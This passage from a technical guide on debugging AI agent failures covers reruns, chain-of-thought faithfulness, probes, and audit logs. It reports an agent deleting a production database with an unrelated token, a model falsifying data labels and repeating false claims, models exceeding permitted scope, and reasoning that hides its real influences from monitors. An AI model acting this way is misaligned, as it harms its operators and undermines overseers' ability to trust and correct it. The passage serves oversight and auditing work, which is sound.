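Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, therefore try to predict the results of reruns without doing them. They removed events from recorded runs one at a time and replayed the rest to see how much changed. They then trained a small statistical model to predict these effects from 13 features of the trace, such as how many other events depend on an event. For kinds of trace the model had not seen in training, its top five choices included 93% of the events with the largest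 effects, compared with about 45% for five events chosen at random.

They also trained a version on the Who&When labels. Without using a language model, it identified the labelled step in 37% of the shorter runs and 24% of the longer ones, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 39% and 19%. This is a strong argument for starting with the trace when a team has thousands of failures. Zhang and colleagues found that their readers were often wrong about individual runs, but all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

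The 93% still depends on replay, however, because replay produced the labels that the predictor learned from. The replay was also deterministic and only removed events, so it did not test whether a correction would have made the run succeed. The researchers converted most of the traces from question-answering, summarising and coding datasets rather than collecting them from agents in use. Cha and colleagues say that actual replay is more accurate when a team can run enough of it.

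Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted two coding agents from intermediate points of 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. If a step caused the failure, the chance of success should fall at that step. Four advanced models read the traces and named the first mistake. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest models also reported mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs.

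These results come from two open-weight agents on one kind of task, and a limited number of reruns can miss a small fall. Still, the results are strong evidence against treating a trace reader's answer as an established cause. An edited transcript, like an unedited one, can't show whether the agent would have passed the error on or recovered from it, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out.

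Reruns don't always identify the step where a run went wrong either. *Before the Fall* reran 25 failed runs by smaller models on tasks that included refunds. In 13, the reruns located a point within the run where the failure began. In 5, the agent failed even when it started again from the beginning, so no single step caused the failure. In the other 7, the results were too unstable to give an answer.

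The shop can use both methods by having a trace reader propose three or four steps and then testing those with reruns. It should also test a few steps the reader did not choose, in case the reader missed the cause. If the shop can't rerun the agent, because the provider has retired the model or nobody saved the state, the step the reader named remains a hypothesis. When the evidence fits several causes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the verdict as unresolved.

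## Finding out why the model decided as it did

Reruns can show that correcting the list at step 14 usually leads to the right refund, but they don't explain why the model wrote "refund 184" on the list. To find out why, an investigator can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts) or ask the agent for an explanation afterwards. An investigator who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can also measure its activations (the values it computes internally as it processes each token).

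### The PocketOS confession

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Information Age reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. It then found an access token unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the latest backups were on the same volume. Railway later recovered the data.

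When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced what he called a written confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, a security executive treats this text as an account of what happened and concludes that unconstrained access was the cause. He may be right about the access, but the confession is weak evidence for why the agent used it.

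The model answered Crane's question by writing new text from a new context, which would normally include the earlier conversation and his question. Processing the earlier text may give a model some real information about how it came to write it, but the new answer is not guaranteed to match the earlier decision. Crane had also just lost a database, so an apology was a likely reply whatever the cause was.

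The trace could confirm some of the confession, such as the claim that the agent never read Railway's documentation, but other parts are harder to check. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but also that deleting a volume is about the most destructive action possible and that it should have asked first. It may have misunderstood what it was deleting, or it may have understood the danger and ignored its rules. Separate credentials for each environment would help in both cases, but rewording the rules would help only in the second. Text the agent wrote before the deletion might show which explanation is right, but both articles quote only what it wrote afterwards.

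A model's later explanations can also be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

The shop can still ask its agent about the $184 refund, because the answer may suggest something to test. The shop should log the exact question and the answer as a separate event after the end of the run. It can also ask several times from the same saved context. If the agent gives the customer's message as the reason one time and the order number another time, the shop will know not to rely on either answer.

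### Whether the reasoning mentions what mattered

A chain of thought is better evidence because the model writes it before the outcome is known, and it becomes part of the text that leads to the action. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating it as an explanation, because it can leave out what drove the answer. The paper estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treat them as explanations.

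Researchers usually test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint, including a user's opinion, hidden data that gave the answer, and information the model was not supposed to have. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The Decoder reports that these rates fell to 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts. Models trained to exploit the hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

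Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, in 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the 2025 figures don't describe reasoning models in general. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A customer who receives only the answers would miss most of them. These percentages also depend on how researchers classify the texts. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

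Models also omit things from their stated reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For example, a model may answer "yes" to two questions that can't both have that answer, and give a different line of reasoning for each. Models trained to reason at length do this less often, but still do it.

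### What a comparison can show about one decision

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured influences that nobody had planted. They gave models patients' details and asked for a diagnosis, then removed one detail and asked again, sampling at least a thousand chains of thought in each condition. If the model gives an answer at rate p₁ with the detail and p₀ without it, then at least

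R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the answers given with the detail depended on it, assuming that the detail doesn't reduce the number of answers the model would have reached anyway.

On a thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the model's correct answers, and a question about thyroid medication influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a factor in its written reasoning. It needed that reasoning to solve these cases, so the reasoning was not just a justification for an answer it had already reached. When it had to answer at once, the probability of the correct answer was below 1%.

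Bürger and colleagues then checked how these details influenced the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written from a prompt without the detail, added the detail to that prompt, and made the model answer immediately. The effect fell to about 7% of its full size for the patient's sex and 14% for the medication question. Both details therefore affected the answer mostly by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them. The study covered harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

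R gives the minimum share of answers that depended on the detail, but it can't show whether a particular answer did. Suppose the refund agent approves 80% of borderline claims when the customer mentions ten years of loyalty, and 60% when the same customer doesn't. Then R is 25%, so at least a quarter of the approvals given after the remark depended on it.

The wrong amount is easier to explain. Suppose the agent refunds $184 in 6% of reruns of the kettle case. The engineer changes the order number from 184 to 207 everywhere in the restored copy, and the agent now refunds $184 in only 0.1% of reruns. R is then about 98%. If the agent also refunds $207 in about 6% of the new reruns, the engineer can be fairly sure that the model sometimes copies the order number into the amount. The model would almost never have chosen $184 without that number in its input, so copying very probably explains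 the original refund too. This test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning or weights.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning text may still tell developers enough to monitor a model, even though it leaves things out. METR compares the text to a scratchpad. A model that has to plan or keep track of many steps needs somewhere to write them, and a reader can learn from what it writes there.

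Bürger and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues that supports this. When a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything they were checking for. OpenAI found something similar when it told Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems, which needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, while writing software. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that checked the full run for unrelated mathematics always detected it.

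These results can be reconciled with the thyroid study. A patient's sex can shift a diagnosis slightly at many points without the model ever writing a sentence about it, but the model has to write out a long calculation. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will show up in the text if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it, though they have not tested this. If they are right, the refund agent's reasoning should be a good guide to how it split a refund across three items and two discounts, but a poor guide to why it copied 184 into a field, because copying takes almost no work.

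Reasoning text can also show that a model knew about a rule it broke. UK AISI tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks and read its raw reasoning. OpenAI reports that in the runs most likely to lead to out-of-scope actions, the model always considered what it was allowed to do and often went beyond it. From the tool calls alone, a reviewer might have thought the model had missed the restriction. The model also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

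### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

If written reasoning is most informative on hard tasks, it may become less informative as models improve and more tasks become easy for them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Monitorability is how well a reader, usually another model, can tell from the available text what a model did or what influenced it.

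OpenAI attributes most of the decrease to shorter chains of thought, which are sometimes empty or nearly so. When Astra wrote longer ones, most of the gap closed. The gap remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion influenced a medical answer. In both, the reasoning gave a plausible independent justification and left out the real influence. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning than earlier models.

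Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. Researchers gave models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These results show that Astra can often control its reasoning when told to, but not that it habitually hides things, and OpenAI found no sign that it can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Monitors that saw the reasoning still generally did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

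Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design, which uses looped transformers, alarmed several safety experts. Their main fear was that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. Anthropic also describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning text, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

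A company that changes models should check how much reasoning the new model writes before it takes consequential actions. A cheaper, faster model that approves refunds without writing any reasoning may get more of them right but leave investigators less evidence when it gets one wrong.

### What customers receive

Even when a model writes a long chain of thought, the customer may never see it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation, no setting returns the raw text. The customer can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models the summary is off by default, so the reasoning field is empty unless the customer asks for it. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the other providers in the table.

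| Service | Reasoning available to the customer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary by default when reasoning is on; full text only in encrypted form |
| Anthropic, newer models | Empty by default, summary on request; full text only in encrypted form |
| OpenAI, o-series and GPT-5.5 | Summary only |
| Google Vertex AI | Full text in its Agent Studio console; only a signed code through the programming interface |
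| AWS Bedrock | Depends on the model's provider |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own servers | Full text, if the software saves it |

*Beyond Training* also lists a setting that it says returns Anthropic's raw reasoning, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this. A team should therefore check the other entries against each provider's current documentation before choosing a model, and again after each update.

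Summaries help, but less than the original would. If the raw reasoning read "amount 184, from order 184", the summary might include only that the model had prepared the refund, omitting the clue. How much either helps also depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues, who used models to predict whether an answer was correct. The benefit of a summary or full trace depended on how capable the predicting model was and whether it was also given the prompt.

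PocketOS would have been in this position even with a careful record. On Opus 4.6, reasoning is off unless the harness turns it on, and even then the company could have read only a summary, with somewhat more detail in the first few lines. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* gives another reason for caution with this model, noting that a technical error exposed some of its reasoning to the oversight signal during training. The error affected relatively few episodes, but a model that learns from judgements of its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good.

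Anthropic's format also affects what the shop should log:

- An empty reasoning block means that the model reasoned and the text is hidden, while a missing block means that it skipped reasoning, so the log should keep empty blocks.
- The bill counts the hidden tokens. Comparing the billed output with the visible output gives a rough idea of how much the model reasoned before a refund.
- Each block carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness has to return it unchanged when it sends back a tool result, so a team that wants to restart a run midway should save it even though nobody at the shop can read it.

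The encrypted copy of the reasoning limits the experiments the engineer can run. If she changes the order number from 184 to 207 but leaves in an encrypted block that mentions 184, the model receives both numbers. She should restart from before the block, which in the kettle run means from the beginning. She can't edit the hidden reasoning either, because the server ignores any text she puts in the field of an empty block. Changing models may not work, since Anthropic warns that earlier models can't read the blocks from Claude Fable 5.1.

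The shop can't rely on asking the model for the hidden text, because several newer Claude models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in an answer. The shop can still establish what the agent received and did, and test causes by changing the input. But it loses direct evidence of any assumption or plan that the model wrote only in the hidden text. Outside investigators sometimes get the raw text from the developer, but an ordinary customer shouldn't expect to.

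### Recomputing activations from saved tokens

The holder of the weights has another option. At each position in a text, a model's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point and on the weights:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; W)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens, W is the weights and hₜ is the set of activations at position t. The server picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, but the record already contains the token it picked. An engineer can therefore feed the saved tokens through the same model months later and recover the activations without having saved them during the run. Bürger and colleagues relied on this when they loaded saved chains of thought and measured how a changed prompt would affect the answer.

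Saving the activations instead would take far more space. For a model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 values per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per value, the total is

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A run of 200,000 tokens would take up about 262 GB. The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each, take up 0.8 MB. At 10,000 runs a day, the activations would fill about 2.6 petabytes daily, and this counts only one set of values per layer. A team that wants some of them anyway could save a single layer, which comes to 3.3 GB per run, or all the layers for the 500 tokens around each refund, at about 655 MB per refund.

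Recomputing requires a record of the exact tokens, because software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. The record must also include the hidden reasoning, anything the provider's server added to the prompt, and a separate sequence for each context that the harness rewrote. Hardware and serving software can introduce the same small rounding differences that affect live reruns. These may not matter for a broad question, such as whether the model was processing a price, but they could matter for a close choice between two tokens.

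A customer of a commercial provider can't meet these conditions alone. The shop has most of the text but not the weights or the readable reasoning. The provider has the weights but may delete its copy of the run after a few weeks. If the shop keeps the encrypted blocks and the provider keeps the old weights and the means to decrypt the blocks, together they could in principle recompute the activations behind the $184 refund. With an open-weight model, the shop could recompute them alone.

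### What interpretability tools can read

Activations are just long lists of numbers, and researchers need tools to interpret them. A common one is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. In its simplest form, it computes

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at one position, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. To examine the refund, an engineer could collect examples in which the model had or had not read the item's price, train a probe to tell them apart, and apply it at the point where the model wrote 184. A high probability would suggest that the model had information about the price available at that point.

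The model could have had the price without using it, so researchers also use ablation, in which they remove part of the activations and see whether the output changes. If removing the information about the order number makes the model much less likely to output 184, the order number probably contributed to the mistake.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied such tools to three open-weight reasoning models. In a study of reasoning about software security flaws, probes and ablations showed signs that the models represented relevant information and that it affected their output. But a monitor given the reference answer did no better on new examples than always guessing the most common answer. In a study of factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor correctly separated the answers that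 had changed from those that hadn't, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Finding a relevant signal inside a model therefore doesn't necessarily explain its decision. These studies also tested code and factual questions, so they don't show that the tools work on an agent's run of 200,000 tokens, with tool results, summaries and other people's text mixed in. *Beyond Training* describes monitoring of internal activations as still in research, and OpenAI lists such monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. Bürger and colleagues expect that identifying the key factors in a model's computation will require significant advances.

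Before using a probe in an investigation, a team should test it on agent runs with a known cause. For the refund agent, it could remove the price from half of a set of order records, run the agent on all of them, and check whether the probe can tell the two halves apart in runs it wasn't trained on. If the probe can't, its reading of the real $184 refund shouldn't count as evidence.

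## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

Every method so far, from reading a trace to probing activations, relies on the record. If the record of the $184 refund is missing one lookup of the order, the remaining entries may still look normal, and an investigator may examine a run that differs from the one that happened. The shop therefore needs to check that the record contains everything that happened and that nobody has changed it since.

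### A tidy log with missing parts

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs in which models worked on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Each model handled each case three or eight times. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the cases, but it called the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

One data error was a trade with a negative price. The agent's recorded decision in all three runs was to quarantine it, but only the first run included a call to pass the case to a person. The logs listed the names of the tools but did not consistently keep their arguments and results, so an investigator might not be able to tell whether that call went through or what the agent had read before making it.

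Other faults in these logs were harder to notice:

- When the decisions on a case differed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and put empty lists where the tool outputs belonged. A reader could conclude that the tools had returned nothing.
- When the software found no valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default without marking it. For data errors the default was "quarantine", so the three matching decisions on the negative price may not all have come from the model.
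- The logs gave the temperature as zero for the Claude models, but the requests had never included a temperature.

Agreement between runs doesn't reveal missing entries either. In a follow-up, *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two small models on eight cases three times each, then deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from copies of the 48 records. After both kinds of deletion, the runs of each case still agreed perfectly and the records still passed a format check. A check for required tools detected the deletions in 24 of the 48 records. It missed the others because the tools were optional in those cases.

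The dispatcher, the code that runs the tools, added each call to a second list as it finished. This list revealed the deletions in all 48 cases and raised no false alarms. But the same program produced both lists, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

### Numbers, endings and playback

A team can begin by checking the sequence numbers for gaps. If the log contains events 41 and 43 of a run but not event 42, then event 42 happened and its record is missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check never raises a false alarm, provided the source numbers its events without skipping any.

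But the check can miss events lost at the end of the log. If the harness crashes and events 44 and 45 never reach the log, the numbers from 1 to 43 look complete. Kekatos and colleagues have each source regularly send a short message with the highest number it has used. If the last message gives 45 and the log stops at 43, two events are missing. If the messages stop, the team knows it can't account for anything after the last one. Ordinary monitoring data is more ambiguous. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) points out that a missing OpenTelemetry span may mean that nothing happened, that the software kept only a sample of spans, or that the agent died.

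The harness should assign each call a sequence number when the model proposes it, before the call can fail. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes a logging add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that ran only after successful tool calls. Claude Code sends a different signal after a failed call, so the add-on never recorded failed commands. If the add-on had numbered its own entries, the numbers would have had no gaps, even though the failed commands were missing.

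Next, the team checks that every start event has a matching end event. The shop can check whole runs the same way, by comparing the customer messages it passed to the agent with the runs that have a final event.

The third check is a strict playback, which should use every stored response and finish at the recorded outcome. If a stored response is left over, the record may be missing the step where the agent requested it.

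The request hashes saved during the run can also reveal gaps that a reader would miss. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its refusal. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, though all of these records read as complete. The next request to the model would have contained the refusal, so a context rebuilt from the record would not match that request's hash.

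### Ten thousand refunds and sixty left over

None of these checks can find an action that the harness never handled. To find one, the shop has to compare its log with the records of a system that the agent doesn't control, which is called reconciliation. Suppose the payment service's ledger shows 10,000 refunds from the agent's account in September. The harness sends the tool call's identifier with every payment request, so for each refund the shop can look for a logged call with the same identifier, order number and amount. If it finds a match for 9,940 refunds, it should investigate the other 60.

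An unmatched refund isn't necessarily a wrong one. The shop might find these explanations:

| Explanation | Refunds |
|---|---|
| The run crashed or timed out after the harness sent the request | 38 |
| An employee used the agent's account to issue the refund | 9 |
| The payment service processed a repeated request twice | 6 |
| Unknown | 7 |

The first three groups each suggest a fix. The harness can save the start event before it sends a request, employees can use their own accounts, and the payment service can reject a second request with the same identifier. The seven unexplained refunds matter most, because they may have been issued without going through the harness. The payment service's access log may show which credential was used for each request and which machine sent it.

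The shop should also check that every successful refund in the agent's log appears in the ledger. Suppose the log contains 9,952 successful refunds, and 12 of them have no match in the ledger. Those 12 may have reached the ledger in October, or they may never have gone through. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the names for these two tests from auditing. Completeness means that the record contains every event, and occurrence means that every recorded event happened.

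Each kind of action needs its own outside record. Zhao checks an agent's emails against a mail gateway's log. For a coding agent, *ExecWeave* (2026) argues for an observer in the operating system, because an application's trace may record an instruction to change a file without proving that the file changed.

Sometimes the correct result of a check is "unknown". Suppose the shop claims that its agent read the order before every refund in September. A single complete record of a refund without a lookup would contradict the claim, even if other records were missing. To support the claim, the shop would need evidence that it had recorded every refund and that a lookup preceded each one. Otherwise, Zhao's rule is to call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. The shop has 60 unmatched refunds, so it could not call its claim supported.

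Kekatos and colleagues prove that a checker needs this third answer when it has a deadline and evidence may fail to arrive. The checker can't distinguish a lost report from an event that never happened, so if it must return yes or no, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

### Why failed runs lose more of their records

A log's overall match rate can hide gaps in the runs that need investigating. The shop's log matches 99.4% of its 10,000 refunds, so 60 records are missing. Suppose that 200 of the refunds came from runs that crashed or timed out, and that 38 of the missing records belong to those runs. The log then lacks 19% of the refunds from those runs, compared with about 0.2% (22 of 9,800) of the rest.

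The event that ends a run badly often stops the logging too:

- In a crash, the harness loses any entries that it still holds in memory. *AgentTrace* (2026), for example, sends its monitoring data in batches in the background.
- After a timeout, the harness may stop waiting for a refund that the payment service then completes, so the log never receives the confirmation.
- A reset of the agent's container, the isolated environment it runs in, can erase any logs stored inside.
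- When an output exceeds a size limit, the software may cut off the end, which is often where the error message appears.

The harness should therefore send entries to storage outside the container as it creates them. AgentTrace also lets the agent continue if logging fails. That may be reasonable for an agent that summarises documents, but an agent that moves money should send a refund only after the harness has safely stored the start event.

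The same pattern appeared in Khatchadourian's follow-up, in which a model checked a banking agent's proposed changes to accounts. When the checker returned an answer, it was valid 98% of the time. But it gave a valid answer for only 70% of the proposals it should have checked, mainly because 259 of the 916 came with too much text to send. In a smaller test, the checker had to judge a referral offer without knowing the date. In 17 of 40 attempts, it reached its output limit without giving a usable answer. Excluding these attempts would have removed some of the hardest cases from the results.

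Even a few missing records can make an error rate very uncertain. Suppose the shop reviews the 9,940 recorded refunds and finds 20 wrong amounts, or 0.2%. If all 60 unrecorded refunds were correct, the overall rate is also 0.2%. If all 60 were wrong, the rate is

(20 + 60) / 10,000 = 0.8%.

The shop knows only that the rate lies between these two figures. Sometimes such a range is enough to rank two systems. One of the banking systems completed 70 tasks and had seven unknown results, while another completed at least 81, so the first would have finished behind even if all seven had been successes.

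*SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents that analyse biological data, counts crashed runs as failures, which is the cautious approach. The shop should also report completeness separately for runs that finished, crashed and timed out. If it samples refunds to decide whether to give the agent more autonomy, it should draw the sample from the payment ledger, because a sample from the agent's log can't include the 60 missing refunds.

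### Protecting entries from later changes

A complete log is little use if someone can edit it afterwards. In 2026, investigators found falsified entries in agents' transcripts. Shah and Kathrotia keep approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. The shop can do this by giving the agent's tools no credentials for the log store. The harness can use an account that can add entries but not change or delete them, which makes the storage append-only.

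A hash chain makes later changes visible. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes sealed records for agent runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, each log entry contains its sequence number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, hₙ is its hash, and H is the hash function. Real hash functions take too long to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and dollar amount, and keeps the last three digits.

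| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash if entry 2 said $48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads order 184, price $48 | 000 | 049 | 049 |
| 2 | Agent requests refund of $184 | 049 | 529 | 393 |
| 3 | Payment service confirms $184 | 529 | 890 | 938 |

If someone later changes the amount in entry 2 to $48 so that the request seems to match the order, the shop will get 393 when it recomputes that entry's hash, but the log will still contain 529. If that person also changes the stored hash to 393, entry 3 will still list 529 as the previous hash. The checker in aiAuthZ reports the first break it finds and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or a wrong hash for the entry itself.

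The shop also needs a copy of the latest hash, here 890, in a place that the log's administrators can't change. Otherwise an administrator with full access could rebuild the whole chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that an append-only log running within its operator's own systems still requires trust in that operator. The shop could send the latest hash every hour to an outside timestamping service or to storage that prevents overwriting.

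Shah and Kathrotia report that one such system, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), typically added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

### When an unchanged entry is false

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If Khatchadourian's logs had used one, the entries that wrongly gave the temperature as zero would have passed the check, because nobody had changed them. A chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao gives the example of a signed and chained log that lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway shows four.

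Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain by adding it to a coding harness and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. They also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

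Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against an outside record. Dai and colleagues gave models and people 115 unaltered records and copies of them with one careful change each. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

A second log kept outside the harness worked much better. Dai and colleagues used it to record every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed, then compared it with the harness's record in both directions. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered three harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on runs lasting hours.

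The second log needs to cover programs as well as messages. In another test, the harness sent the model a message that a failed software test had passed, so the message log contained the same false statement as the harness's record. The exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, showed the failure in all 11 cases.

The model's provider may hold a third copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their log exactly. In a disputed refund, the shop could make the same comparison if its provider stores calls and the shop requests them before they expire.

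## Keeping records: retention, privacy and legal duties

The provider's copy and the shop's own record can help settle a disputed refund only while they exist, and the shop has good reasons to delete both. The kettle run includes a customer's name, address and complaint, and longer runs may include employees' emails or a password that a tool printed by mistake. Anyone who breaks into the log store gets all of it. The shop therefore faces pressure from privacy law and many business customers to keep less text for less time, but an engineer needs the exact text to replay a run.

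### Ways to keep less

Passwords and access keys are the easiest things to leave out. The harness can replace each one with a label such as "payment key 3" before it writes the log entry, and playback will still work. It can also store a keyed hash, which is computed with a secret key so that outsiders can't test guesses against it. After the PocketOS deletion, for instance, an investigator would want to know which token the agent had found but not need the token itself.

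Personal data is harder to remove because the model reads it and may act on it. Replacing a customer's name with "Customer 1" throughout usually leaves the trace readable. But an order number can identify a customer indirectly, so a strict filter might replace order number 184 with "Order A". The trace would then show a lookup of Order A, a price of $48 and a refund of $184, with no sign that the refund matched the order number. Rerunning the model on the filtered text wouldn't reproduce the error, because the model would no longer receive the order number.

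Redaction also changes the saved text, so it no longer matches the hash of the original request. The harness should therefore hash both the original, to identify the real request, and the redacted version, to find a match during playback. Playback may still fail if the ordinary code uses the redacted values, for example to check that an email address is valid.

Encrypting a record preserves its exact text and limits who can read it. Anthropic encrypts conversations with its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Some customers can also supply their own encryption keys.

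If the shop encrypts each customer's text with a separate key, it can make one customer's text unreadable, even in old backups, by deleting that key. If the hash chain covers the encrypted entries, it will still pass its check after the shop deletes the key, whereas removing the entries would break it.

The shop could also store only hashes, but a hash is useful only if someone still has a copy of the text to check against it. Plain hashes don't protect short values, such as refund amounts. There are only 20,000 possible refunds from one cent to $200, so a computer can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches.

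| What the shop keeps | Known outcome | Readable trace | Playback | Restart with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text and snapshots, encrypted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data replaced with consistent labels | Yes | Mostly | If the code accepts the labels | Only on altered text |
| Personal data blanked out | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Everything at first, context receipts later | Yes | Until the switch | Until the switch | Until the switch |
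| Hashes only | From the payment ledger | No | No | No |

The first row assumes that the keys still exist. Encryption also works well with the earlier suggestion to switch to receipts later for agents that move money. Snapshots may need to be deleted sooner than traces, because a copy of the order database contains every customer's data, including customers who never contacted the agent. Saving only the rows that the agent read or changed reduces this problem, but then a restarted agent can't look up anything else.

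### What the model providers keep

A company that deletes its own text quickly may hope to recover it from the model's provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both use 30 days as their main retention period, with many exceptions.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to enforce its policies. It also stores application state, the data a feature needs to work. Its Responses interface stores responses for at least 30 days by default, while the older Chat Completions interface generally stores no state. A customer who needs evidence should rely only on the application state, because the monitoring logs exist for OpenAI's own purposes.

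Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* still gives the periods that Ezell and colleagues cited, with deletion within 30 days by default and retention of flagged conversations for up to two years. The company may keep the classifier scores for flagged conversations for up to seven years. However, Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, where it keeps the content for 30 days. For other models, the shop should treat 30 days as the normal maximum and should not rely on Anthropic to keep a copy.

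Both companies also offer zero data retention, under which they don't store prompts and responses after answering. Customers need approval for it, and it covers less than the name suggests:

| Service | Default | Under zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | Monitoring logs up to 30 days; responses at least 30 days | Not stored, with some exceptions |
| OpenAI, hosted agents | Monitoring logs 30 days; state until deleted | Not eligible |
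| Anthropic, most models | Deleted within 30 days | Not stored after the response |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | 30 days | Unavailable unless Anthropic expressly authorises it |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes the transcript | Not eligible |

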